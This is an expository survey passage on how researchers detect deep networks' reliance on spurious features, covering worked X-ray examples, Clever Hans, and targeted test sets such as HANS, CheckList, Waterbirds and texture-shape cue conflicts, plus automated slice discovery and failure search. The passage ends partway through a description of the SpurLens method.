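# Detecting improper reliance on spurious features in deep networks: interpretability and targeted test sets

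## What improper reliance is and why an ordinary test misses it

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights so that the network's outputs match the labels on a collection of examples. Developers usually then evaluate the network on an ordinary test set, which is held-out data from the same source as the training data. A network can score well on this test while relying on a cue irrelevant to the task, and then fail on data from other sources. Researchers look for this fault by examining how the network reaches its answers, or by testing it on inputs where the irrelevant cue does not accompany the right answer.

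Suppose two networks have to decide whether a chest X-ray shows a disease. A small hospital tag appears on 95% of the diseased X-rays and 5% of the healthy ones, perhaps because the hospital that tags its films also treats the sicker patients. The first network looks only at the tag and answers "diseased" whenever it is present. The second looks at the lungs and is right 95% of the time. On an ordinary test set of 1,000 diseased and 1,000 healthy patients, the first network gets 950 right in each group, so it scores 95%, the same as the second.

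The scores separate only when the tag stops going with the disease:

| Test set | Tag on diseased | Tag on healthy | Tag reader | Lung reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Correlation removed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Correlation reversed | 5% | 95% | 5% | 95% |

A larger test set from the same hospitals would not help, since it would only measure the same 95% more precisely. The ordinary test set does contain 100 images on which tag and diagnosis disagree, and the tag reader gets all of them wrong. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a measure that would reveal this failure, the worst-group error, which is the error on the combination of label and cue that the model handles worst. For the tag reader it is 100%. But somebody can compute it only if they already suspect the tag and have a record of which images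 carry one.

The tag is a spurious feature, which is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. The state of the lungs is a core feature because it bears on the right answer. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes the model's output. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious feature, works on ordinary test data and fails when the feature no longer predicts the label.

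*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups a wide range of failures under the name "shortcut learning", including a real pneumonia model that picked up a metal token on the scans. Its simplest example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted shape. At least three rules fit the original images: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test on images of the same kind can't show which rule the network learned.

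An ordinary test can rank the wrong model first, because a model can score well by relying on irrelevant information. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained models to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so the scale of those values is irrelevant and stretching it doesn't change how the algorithms behave. A model given all the usual descriptions of the problem reached an R² of 0.85 on the ordinary test (1 would be perfect prediction), but only 0.23 after the stretching. A model given only descriptions that stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 both times.

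### Correlation, use and impropriety

People who say that a model "has a spurious correlation" often conflate three questions: whether the cue correlates with the label in the data, whether the model uses the cue, and whether that use is improper. Counting how often the cue and the label occur together answers the first question. It doesn't answer the second, because the same training set can produce a model that reads the lungs or one that reads the tag. The third depends on the task, so even a full account of the data and the model would not answer it.

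Tanaka and colleagues formally define a spurious feature as one that adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides during training, but not during deployment. This definition is precise, but applying it requires a claim about deployment data that nobody has seen yet. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) instead calls a correlation spurious if it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. By that definition, some spurious correlations are sampling errors, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on pictures of waterbirds. Others reflect facts about the world. Waterbirds do spend more time over water than landbirds, but a classifier meant to identify the bird should not rely on the background. If the task were to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background would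 be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one.

It is hard to draw a clean rule for when reliance on background is improper, because background can be informative. Cows do stand on grass, and people use such context too. Geirhos and colleagues note that human observers react faster to objects in expected surroundings. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial data with one core feature and one shortcut feature. They point out that when the two correlate, even the best possible classifier relies on the shortcut to some degree, so they count only reliance beyond what that classifier shows as bias.

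Image classifiers have missed cows on beaches and labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. People cope much better when the usual context is missing. So grass seems to be fair evidence of a cow for a program that sorts farm photographs, but poor evidence for one that has to spot a cow on a motorway.

*The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) closely examines 65 papers and finds that researchers object to correlations for four different reasons: the feature is irrelevant to the task, the correlation will not hold on new data, a human would not use it, or using it does harm. These criteria can conflict. Online abuse falls disproportionately on minority groups, so a mention of such a group predicts toxicity even on new data, but a filter that uses this correlation will do harm by flagging innocent mentions.

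Improper reliance is reliance on a feature that, by the standards of the task, should not influence the answer. Someone has to decide what those standards are, which is easy for the hospital tag but for background requires an argument about what the system is for.

### Clever Hans

Many researchers call this behaviour in a model the Clever Hans effect, after Wilhelm von Osten's horse in Berlin, which seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof. A committee examined the horse in September 1904, but it looked only for tricks and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst settled whether the horse could do arithmetic by changing the conditions of the test, as he reports in *Clever Hans*.

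Pfungst first held up number cards that nobody present could see. The horse tapped the right number in 8% of these 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the answer. When the horse wore large blinders, it was right in 6% of the trials in which it could not see the questioner and 89% of those in which it could. The cue was therefore visual, and by watching von Osten, Pfungst found that it was a slight upward jerk of the head when the taps reached the right number. He then asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but deliberately kept still until the count reached 14, and the horse tapped 14.

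All three manipulations have counterparts in the X-ray example. Hiding the card breaks the correlation between the cue and the answer, the blinders remove the cue, and the late head movement makes the cue indicate a wrong answer.

The episode also shows how a careless version of such a test can mislead. The blinders that von Osten first supplied were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had seen the questioner. The horse answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which the horse could not see the questioner, so it seemed to need no visual signal.

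### Why training favours easy cues

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average error on labeled images, but it does not specify which features the network should use. Usually many different rules fit the data about equally well, a condition known as underspecification, and which one the network learns depends partly on how easy each is to learn. For example, a bright tag in the corner of an X-ray is a simpler pattern than a faint shadow in a lung, so the network may rely on the tag if both predict the label.

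Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. Earlier work tended to mix the two. In their artificial data, the core feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. Networks still relied too heavily on a shortcut that agreed only 85% of the time when its signal was 64 times as strong. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units produced it, and further depth increased it. The effect also appeared in images of two coloured shapes, where ResNet-18, a standard image network, favoured the larger shape even when the colour of the smaller one predicted the label better.

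*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a proof for one small case, a two-layer network whose inputs are strings of plus and minus ones. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so the network has to combine them. The third entry alone is a cue that usually matches the label. The network is trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples.

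The weight on the cue grows exponentially fast. The network soon classifies the majority of examples, those in which cue and label agree, correctly and by a wide margin. Those examples then produce too little error to drive much further learning, and the true rule stays suppressed. As the inputs get longer, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority, even with enough data to learn the true rule if the cue were absent.

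The theorem assumes an extreme correlation, in which the minority's share of the data shrinks towards zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if the share stays constant, the network keeps the cue but eventually learns the true rule too.

Other theoretical work also finds that spurious features have an early advantage, but what happens later is less settled. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that the network learns the spurious feature faster at the start. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) also finds a head start for shortcuts, but concludes that the noise in small-batch training eventually favours core features, whereas training on the whole dataset at every step favours shortcuts. This seems to conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar's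 result, in which a network trained on small batches ends up with the shortcut. The two results may be compatible, since the first concerns which solutions are stable under noise and the second concerns a limited training run with almost no counterexamples. In practice, a developer cannot tell from the training procedure whether a model relies on core features or shortcuts, and has to examine the model itself.

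### Two routes and the line between them

One way to examine a model is with white-box methods, which use its weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes on an input) or its gradients (how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each value). Some produce an attribution, which scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output and is often shown as a heatmap. On a tagged X-ray, researchers hope the heatmap will highlight the corner with the tag. Other methods train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that one of these features represents the tag.

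The other way is to choose the inputs and watch the outputs. A method that uses only these is called a black-box method. Its main tool is the targeted test set, made up of inputs selected, edited or generated so that a cue no longer goes with the label. The set may consist of counterfactual pairs, two inputs that differ in one feature and ideally nothing else, such as the same X-ray with and without its tag. Or it may concentrate on a slice, a subset of the data that shares a describable property, such as healthy patients with tagged films. Geirhos and colleagues add that the right answer must stay well defined, since a classifier's response to white noise, for example, is hard to mark as correct or mistaken.

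The routes therefore differ in whether the method reads the model's internals (white-box) or only its outputs on chosen inputs (black-box). A tool's name does not always show which kind it is, and some tools described as explanation or interpretability methods are black-box. LIME, a popular explanation method from 2016, hides parts of an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. It produces a heatmap much like those of white-box attribution methods, but it never reads the network's internals. Some language-model agents are called interpretability tools, although they only send a model new inputs and read its answers.

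Cohen et al. (2025) describe a less clear-cut case in *Identifying Spurious Correlations Using Counterfactual Alignment*. They generate altered images using one classifier, then feed them to other classifiers to see whether those classifiers' outputs change too. This is a black-box test for the classifiers that receive the finished images, regardless of how the images were made.

Methods for detecting improper reliance can be compared by their coverage, requirements and reliability. Coverage is the range of cues, kinds of data and models that a method can handle. Requirements include labour, computing time and access to the model's weights, which outsiders often cannot obtain. An unreliable method may miss a cue that the model uses, or raise a false alarm by reporting one that the model does not use. Both errors are hard to measure on a real model because nobody knows all the cues it uses.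 Experimenters therefore train models with a planted shortcut, a cue added deliberately, and check whether a method finds it.

The remaining standard is the ability to find unknown failures, meaning reliance that the person searching had no reason to suspect. A developer who already suspects the hospital tag can edit it out of some images and compare the model's answers, just as von Osten used ear-muffs to test his own theory of how the horse received its questions. It is harder to find a cue that nobody suspects.

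## Test sets built by hand around a suspected cue

The simplest way to build a targeted test set is to select existing examples where the suspected cue is absent or misleading, such as tagged X-rays of healthy patients. These inputs are real, but there may be few of them, and they may differ from the others in more than the tag. For example, the hospital that tags its X-rays may have older patients.

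A tester can make a counterfactual pair by editing an example to remove the suspected cue, such as a tag. The right answer stays the same, so the model's prediction should too. The tester can also edit the core feature and leave the cue alone. This changes the right answer, but a model that relies on the cue will tend to repeat its old answer.

A cue-conflict test uses an input with two cues that point to different answers, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and records which cue the model follows. For text, testers often use templates, which are sentences with blanks. Filling the blanks from word lists produces thousands of examples, and the template determines the right answer for all of them.

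### Measuring the effect of a cue

Suppose testers take X-rays of 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients and make a tagged and an untagged version of each. A model gets the following numbers right:

| | Tagged version | Untagged version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 diseased patients | 98 | 70 |
| 100 healthy patients | 60 | 96 |

The accuracy gap compares images on which the cue agrees with the label to images on which it conflicts:

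Accuracy gap = Acc(cue agrees) − Acc(cue conflicts)

Here it is (98 + 96)/200 − (70 + 60)/200, or 97% − 65% = 32 points.

Worst-group accuracy is 100% minus the worst-group error. With *y* for the label and *a* for the cue:

Worst-group accuracy = min over all (*y*, *a*) of Acc(*y*, *a*)

The worst group here is healthy patients with a tag, for whom accuracy is 60%. On an ordinary test set in which 95% of diseased and 5% of healthy patients have a tag, the same model would score 95.4%. Worst-group accuracy is sensitive to chance because it is often measured on few images. With 100 images, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

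The flip rate is the share of pairs on which changing the cue changes the prediction. If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer on an input and *x*′ is the edited version, then over *n* pairs:

Flip rate = (number of pairs with *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*′)) / *n*

The model's prediction must have flipped for at least 28 diseased and 36 healthy patients to produce the table, so the flip rate is at least 64/200 = 32%. The flip rate equals the accuracy gap if every flip follows the tag. Flips in the opposite direction raise the flip rate but cancel out in the gap, so a flip rate far above the gap suggests that the model is unstable under any edit. Unlike the other two measures, the flip rate requires pairs but not labels.

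### Tests for language models

In natural language inference, a model has to decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the pairs in MNLI, a standard training set for this task, in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise implied the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and failed to in only 261. A model could therefore do well on them by answering "entailment" whenever the words overlap in this way. They suspected that models might learn this rule, or narrower versions of it for hypotheses that are an unbroken run of words from the premise or a complete grammatical unit of it.

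The HANS test set contains 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. The suspected rules give "entailment" for every pair, but this is correct for only half. For example, a model that relies on word overlap will conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor.

BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, depending on the rule, it was right on 95% to 99% of the pairs where the rule gives the correct answer, but on only 4% to 16% of the pairs where the rule gives the wrong one. Three other models got at most 11% of the latter pairs right. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the models were making the systematic errors that McCoy and colleagues had predicted. Three linguists scored 97% on a sample. Crowd workers scored 76%, but they did about equally well on both kinds of pair, so word overlap does not seem to have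 misled them.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had people who knew each of ten datasets well, often its creators, decide what to test. These experts made small edits to test items, usually changing the right answer. One dataset was DROP, a set of reading questions that require counting and comparison. Its crowd-written questions had patterns that a model could exploit. The most frequent answer to "How many" questions was "2", and questions about the order of events usually followed the order of the paragraph. The experts reordered events, changed dates and added reasoning steps. A strong model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2.

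Models' scores fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points across the ten datasets. People who had not written the edits tried four of the datasets, and their scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points. Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of items on which a model answers the original and all its edited versions correctly. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", for example, the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". A grammar parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of such cases. It seems to attach "with" to one word or the other by default, mostly without using the rest of the phrase.

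Hand-built test sets can show that a model fails, but a good score doesn't show that the model has learned the task, because nobody can write every relevant edit. Gardner and colleagues point out that the same is true of ordinary test sets.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method and software tool modelled on software testing. To help testers come up with suspicions, CheckList gives them a list of language abilities to consider, including negation, names and the order of events. For each ability, they can write simple examples with known answers, edits that should leave the prediction unchanged, or edits that should move it in a known direction.

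In one of their tests, they found a clear case of improper reliance. They gave a BERT model that answers questions about short texts a sentence such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time when the woman was the doctor, but wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time when the man was. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the bias reversed, and the model wrongly chose the woman 60.5% of the time and the man 4.0%.

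Ribeiro and colleagues also tried CheckList on people. The Microsoft team behind a commercial model for judging the sentiment of text spent about five hours with it and found many bugs they had not known about, although they and their customers had already tested the model extensively. In a controlled study, 18 participants each had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received the list of abilities, and six received the list and the template tools:

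| Average per participant | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came with the list. The templates multiplied the number of examples but raised the average number of serious bugs found by less than one, a difference too small to mean much with six people per group. Testers who start without a suspected cue therefore seem to gain more from prompts about what to test than from faster ways of writing examples. Not all of these bugs were shortcuts, since a model that fails to treat "less pessimistic" as "more optimistic" may just lack a skill.

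### Tests for image classifiers

The best-known cue-conflict test arose from a disagreement over whether image networks recognise objects by their shape. Many researchers believed they did, but a few findings suggested otherwise. Networks could still classify images after scrambling had destroyed the overall shape, and they did badly on sketches, which have shape but no texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used only source images that all four had classified correctly.

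Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%. The networks' preference for texture came largely from their training data. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which random painting styles replaced the original textures, it chose the shape 81% of the time.

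This shows which cue dominates, but not that relying on it is improper. Elephant skin, unlike a hospital tag, is decent evidence of what is in the image.

Earlier studies had found that classifiers use backgrounds, and Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much in *Noise or Signal*. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In one version of this test set, called ImageNet-9, the background came from another image of the same class. In a second version, it came from an image of a random class. Accuracy was lower on the second version, by 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and by 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes.

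Those figures are averages over random backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found one that made the network predict the background's class. More accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps, meaning they depended less on the background when the object was in view, even though they were also better at predicting the class from the background alone.

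Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, deliberately built a link between object and background into the Waterbirds dataset, whereas the link in ImageNet arose by itself. They too suspected backgrounds because of earlier work. They pasted photographs of birds onto land or water scenes so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

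A ResNet-50 scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, apparently by memorising the exceptions rather than learning to ignore the background. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, the average was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Such a test result therefore applies only to the trained model tested, and another model with the same design and data may do much better or worse.

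Sagawa and colleagues also formed groups by selecting images without editing them. They suspected that a hair-colour classifier trained on celebrity photographs would rely on gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Its average accuracy was 94.8%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%.

Researchers still used Waterbirds in 2025, mainly to compare training methods meant to reduce reliance on the background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most methods lost worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within the smallest group changed. One method that did slightly better than the paper's own on the original data lost about 34.7%. A good worst-group score therefore holds only for the groups the testers defined, and each group can contain subgroups on which the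 model does badly.

### Cues that people cannot see

The suspected cues so far were ones a person can notice, such as a background or a repeated word. Recent work on vision encoders has tested cues that are nearly invisible. A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other programs use to classify the image or search for similar ones.

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether embeddings depend on how a photograph was taken or processed. Earlier robustness tests had mostly used severe distortions. The study covered 47 encoders, including vision-language models such as CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images paired with captions.

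They first checked whether the embeddings contain information about the camera. They masked the central 95% of each image so that the subject of the photograph would not reveal the answer. A simple classifier then predicted the camera's manufacturer from the embedding, choosing among nine options, where chance accuracy is 11%. Its accuracy exceeded 20% for all of the vision-language encoders and 30% for some.

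This shows that the information is present, but it might not affect anything else the encoder does. To test whether it does, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. The encoder received one photograph and had to find the other one of the pair among distractors. The distractors came from the same type of camera as the query in one condition, and from the same type as the correct answer in the other. The query and the correct answer stayed the same, so any difference in results between the two conditions had to come from the distractors' camera type.

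All of the encoders did worse when the distractors shared the query's camera type. Some fell from near-perfect retrieval to below 85%, and the differences were largest for the vision-language models. The encoders assigned higher similarity to photographs of different things than to two photographs of the same thing, partly because the camera type matched.

The harm depends on how the cue correlates with the image content. Ramos and colleagues ran a similar test with JPEG compression, labelling each image according to the most similar labelled images. Accuracy changed markedly for some encoders when the correct class had different compression from all the others. When they assigned compression levels at random, accuracy was typically only slightly below normal.

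Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Invisible Shortcuts* that encoders learn to do this because camera settings correlate with subjects in the training data. In one large collection of captioned web images, for instance, photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. To test the idea, they gave each ImageNet class its own JPEG setting, varied the share of images that used it, and trained a new ResNet-50 on each version.

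The more strongly class and compression setting were correlated in the training images, the more the compression setting interfered with the network's classifications. When the correlation was strong, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images with the same correlation, so an ordinary test set from the same source as the training data would have shown an improvement. Networks trained on these versions of the data also became better at identifying the camera's manufacturer, although only the compression had changed, so they seem to have learned to detect low-level traces in general.

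In a second experiment, Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on subsets of captioned images, selected so that camera settings and topics were more strongly linked in some subsets than in others. A stronger link again led to more interference. Together these results are good evidence that the training data cause the dependence, at least in networks that learn from labels or captions.

These tests could use a cue that people can't see, as long as there was a record of it. Cameras store their settings in the image file, and compression is easy to control, but someone still had to suspect that the camera might matter.

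### Edits that change more than the cue

An edit meant to alter one feature often alters others, and the model may be reacting to those. The resulting error can be large. On ImageNet-9, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original images and 76.3% on objects with random backgrounds, a drop of 19.9 points. But it scored 82.3% on objects with a new background from the same class. So 13.9 of those points came from rough edges around the pasted object, the loss of the original scene and other side effects, not from a misleading background class. Only the remaining 6 points measure reliance on the background's class, which is why Xiao and colleagues defined their gap as the difference between the same-class and random-background scores.

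A control edit of this kind, which causes the same disturbance but leaves the cue's meaning unchanged, is probably the best answer to the problem. It also changes the picture for text. Ribeiro and colleagues replaced place names in tweets about airlines, which should not affect sentiment, and counted a failure when the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. They did the same with neutral words such as "that" and "the":

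| Share of predictions that changed | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place names replaced | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Neutral words replaced | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% |

Much of the 20.8% for Google may reflect general instability rather than reliance on place names, since swapping neutral words had nearly as much effect. For Microsoft's model, swapping place names had less effect than swapping neutral words. Swapping a name can also change a tweet's meaning. One tweet urged an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba, which makes little sense if Cuba is replaced with Canada.

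Removing a cue can also leave traces of it. Xiao and colleagues covered objects with black rectangles or strips of background to make images meant to show only the background. A network trained only on objects still classified about 23% of these images correctly, against 11% by chance, apparently because the size of the covered area was a clue to the object's class. The researchers chose not to fill the holes with an image-generating network, since it might have learned that a gap in a flower usually contains an insect and added one.

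Waterbirds avoids part of the problem because every image is a composite, so signs of pasting appear in all four groups. Ramos and colleagues use paired photographs that involve no editing. But smartphones and older cameras differ in many ways, so their test shows an effect of camera type without identifying the trace responsible.

### Failures on unfamiliar inputs

A model may fail on a test because the inputs are unlike its training data, rather than because it relies on the suspected cue. Geirhos and colleagues faced this ambiguity with silhouettes and line drawings. Their networks did much worse than people on both, which is consistent with reliance on texture, but a network trained on photographs might do badly on any drawing. They designed the cue-conflict images partly for this reason. If unfamiliar inputs were the only problem, there would be no reason to expect a network to choose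 the texture's class over the shape's class.

In other tests too, errors that consistently follow the cue are much better evidence of reliance on it than a drop in accuracy, which can have many causes. But cue-conflict images are strange, and many were hard for both people and networks. The measured preference for texture excludes answers that matched neither cue.

HANS is more open to this objection than models' very low scores on it suggest. Every pair has full word overlap, so the test never varies the cue. A model that answered "entailment" to all short, simple sentences would produce nearly the same results as one that relied on overlap. As precautions, McCoy and colleagues used only plausible sentences and, where an example depended on how a verb works, chose verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. They also mention an earlier experiment that varied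 the overlap by adding "and true is true" to hypotheses, which lowers the overlap without changing the right answer. That experiment too gave evidence that models use the overlap rule.

Good human scores are a weaker reply. They show that the items are clear enough to answer, but people have seen far more kinds of images and sentences than most models, so an input that is familiar to them may be new to the model.

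Testers can also vary the unfamiliar background that replaces the original scene. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of object recognition, includes control images of cut-out objects on black, white and noise-patterned backgrounds. If a model fails on only one of these backgrounds, that background is the likely cause, but if it fails on all three, the missing scene is a better explanation.

### Tests that enter the training data

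Once researchers publish a test set, its items may end up in the training data of later models, either by accident or because developers want to fix the fault the test exposes. A good score is then weaker evidence that a model does not rely on the suspected cue.

This effect can be strong. McCoy and colleagues enlarged the training data by about 8% by adding 30,000 new sentence pairs built from the HANS templates. None of these pairs appeared in HANS itself. BERT's accuracy on the misleading pairs, which had been between 4% and 16%, rose to 100%.

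They then checked whether the model had dropped the overlap rule or only learned the templates. On a separate set of sentences about comparisons, with full word overlap and different vocabulary, accuracy on misleading pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. They also trained BERT with some templates left out and tested it on those. It did well on some, but when they left out the passive sentences whose hypothesis was true, it got all of these wrong. It had probably learned a new shortcut from the added data, where every passive sentence had a false hypothesis.

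The HANS experiment suggests that a common response, generating fresh examples from the same templates for each new model, isn't enough, since BERT reached 100% without having seen any of the test sentences. Testers need new kinds of examples that present the same cue in other forms, or a private test set. Gardner and colleagues provided no training data in the style of their edited items so that models could not learn the patterns of the edits, but others can still train on the published items.

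Contamination can hide a model's reliance on a cue, but it is much less likely to make a model fail a test that it would otherwise have passed. A failure on an old public test is therefore still informative, but a pass is weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on the cue unless it also does well on new examples.

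## Automated search for failures and for the cues behind them

A hand-built test needs a suspected cue, and several automated methods, nearly all of them black-box, try to supply one. Slice discovery groups a model's errors by similarity and leaves a person to work out what each group has in common. Other methods have a language model propose cues, then test the model on real inputs with and without each cue, or on edited inputs. Some also generate test images.

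### Grouping a model's errors

In the X-ray example, the tag reader makes 100 errors, on 50 healthy patients with a tag and 50 diseased patients without one. Someone looking through these errors in random order might not notice the tag.

A slice discovery algorithm takes a trained model and a set of labelled images and converts each image into an embedding. It then clusters the images so that those in a cluster look similar and the model tends to make the same errors on them. It shows a person typical images from the clusters with the most errors, and the person describes what these images share, such as "healthy patients with a tag". This description is a hypothesis about where the model fails.

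*Domino* (2022) uses embeddings that represent images and text in the same space, so a program can also suggest a phrase that describes a cluster. The PlaneSpot algorithm uses a different embedding and clustering method. Either could miss the hospital tag if its embedding barely reflects a small mark in the corner of an image.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can form correct hypotheses from slices. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and chose five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot each produced four slices per object, for a total of 40. For comparison, the researchers added 20 sets of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 of these 60 sets, with 20 images per set, and wrote down where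 they thought the model failed. They did not know which algorithm had produced each set.

This gave 180 hypotheses. To check them, Johnson and colleagues searched the test data for more images that fitted each description, and found enough for 136 of them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 points below its accuracy on the object in general.

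| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Images fitting the hypothesis, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors in correct hypotheses was statistically significant. Both algorithms had a significant advantage in the number of fitting images, and participants found the algorithms' slices easier to describe than random errors.

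Earlier work had often judged slices by their coherence, meaning how well a single description fits the images. Johnson and colleagues found no significant association between the number of images that fitted a hypothesis and whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. This is probably because these algorithms look for errors, so they can collect the few failures from a group on which the model usually succeeds. For example, 20 images of giraffes behind fences that the model missed would form a coherent slice, even if the model recognised most giraffes behind fences.

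People also interpreted the same images differently. Three participants saw each slice, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices and all different for 30%.

Even a correct hypothesis about where a model fails may not identify the cue behind the failure. All three participants who saw one PlaneSpot slice concluded that the model did badly on broccoli on pizza. The model might rely on the usual surroundings of broccoli, or the pieces on a pizza might be small and partly covered. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a further test that changes the surroundings but not the broccoli.

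Later tools try to make slices easier to interpret. *GH-ESD* (2025) argues that clusters in an embedding space may not match any concept a person would recognise. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write an explanation of each slice. In one case, a car detector had mistaken three barrels for a car, and a wider view showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle sidecar. VISLIX also adds similar correct detections to each slice before calculating its error rates, which should make the slice less misleading. Users can check a hypothesis immediately by describing their own slice and seeing how the detector performs on it.

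*CB-SLICE* (2026) groups errors using a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts and then derives its answer from them. The method can then distinguish errors in recognising a concept from errors on rare combinations of correctly recognised concepts. But it requires training such a network, so it is less convenient for testing a finished model from outside.

### Searching for failures in larger image collections

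Slice discovery can only group errors on images already in a dataset. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which searches for failures in image generators, adds that uneven coverage in such datasets makes it hard to isolate the cause of a failure.

One response is to search a much larger collection. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaVision, a tool that searches about five billion web images. It applies the approach of an earlier tool, AdaTest, to images. In AdaTest, a language model suggests tests for text models and a person chooses which to pursue.

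An AdaVision user types a description such as "stop sign", and the tool retrieves matching images and runs the model being tested on them. The user marks some of the answers as right or wrong. The tool then looks for images that match the description and also resemble the failures, so each round tends to contain more errors than the last. When the user runs out of ideas, the language model GPT-3 suggests new descriptions based on those that have exposed many failures.

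Forty people with training in machine learning tried AdaVision in sessions of 15 to 20 minutes. They found nearly twice as many failures with it as with a plain image search. Twelve of them found at least two distinct bugs with AdaVision, compared with one person using the plain search. The groups of images they found had failure rates two to three times those of the groups Domino found.

Some of these bugs involved spurious features. For example, a large image classifier tended to label kitchen countertops "microwave" and witch hats "cauldron", even when the picture contained no microwave or cauldron. Other bugs did not involve spurious features, such as a commercial detector's failure to find stop signs partly covered in snow.

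Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, removed the person from the search. Their method tests language models that accept images, and it works as follows for an object such as a fire hydrant:

1. GPT-4 lists up to 32 things that often appear with fire hydrants, such as a road, and filters out unsuitable ones.
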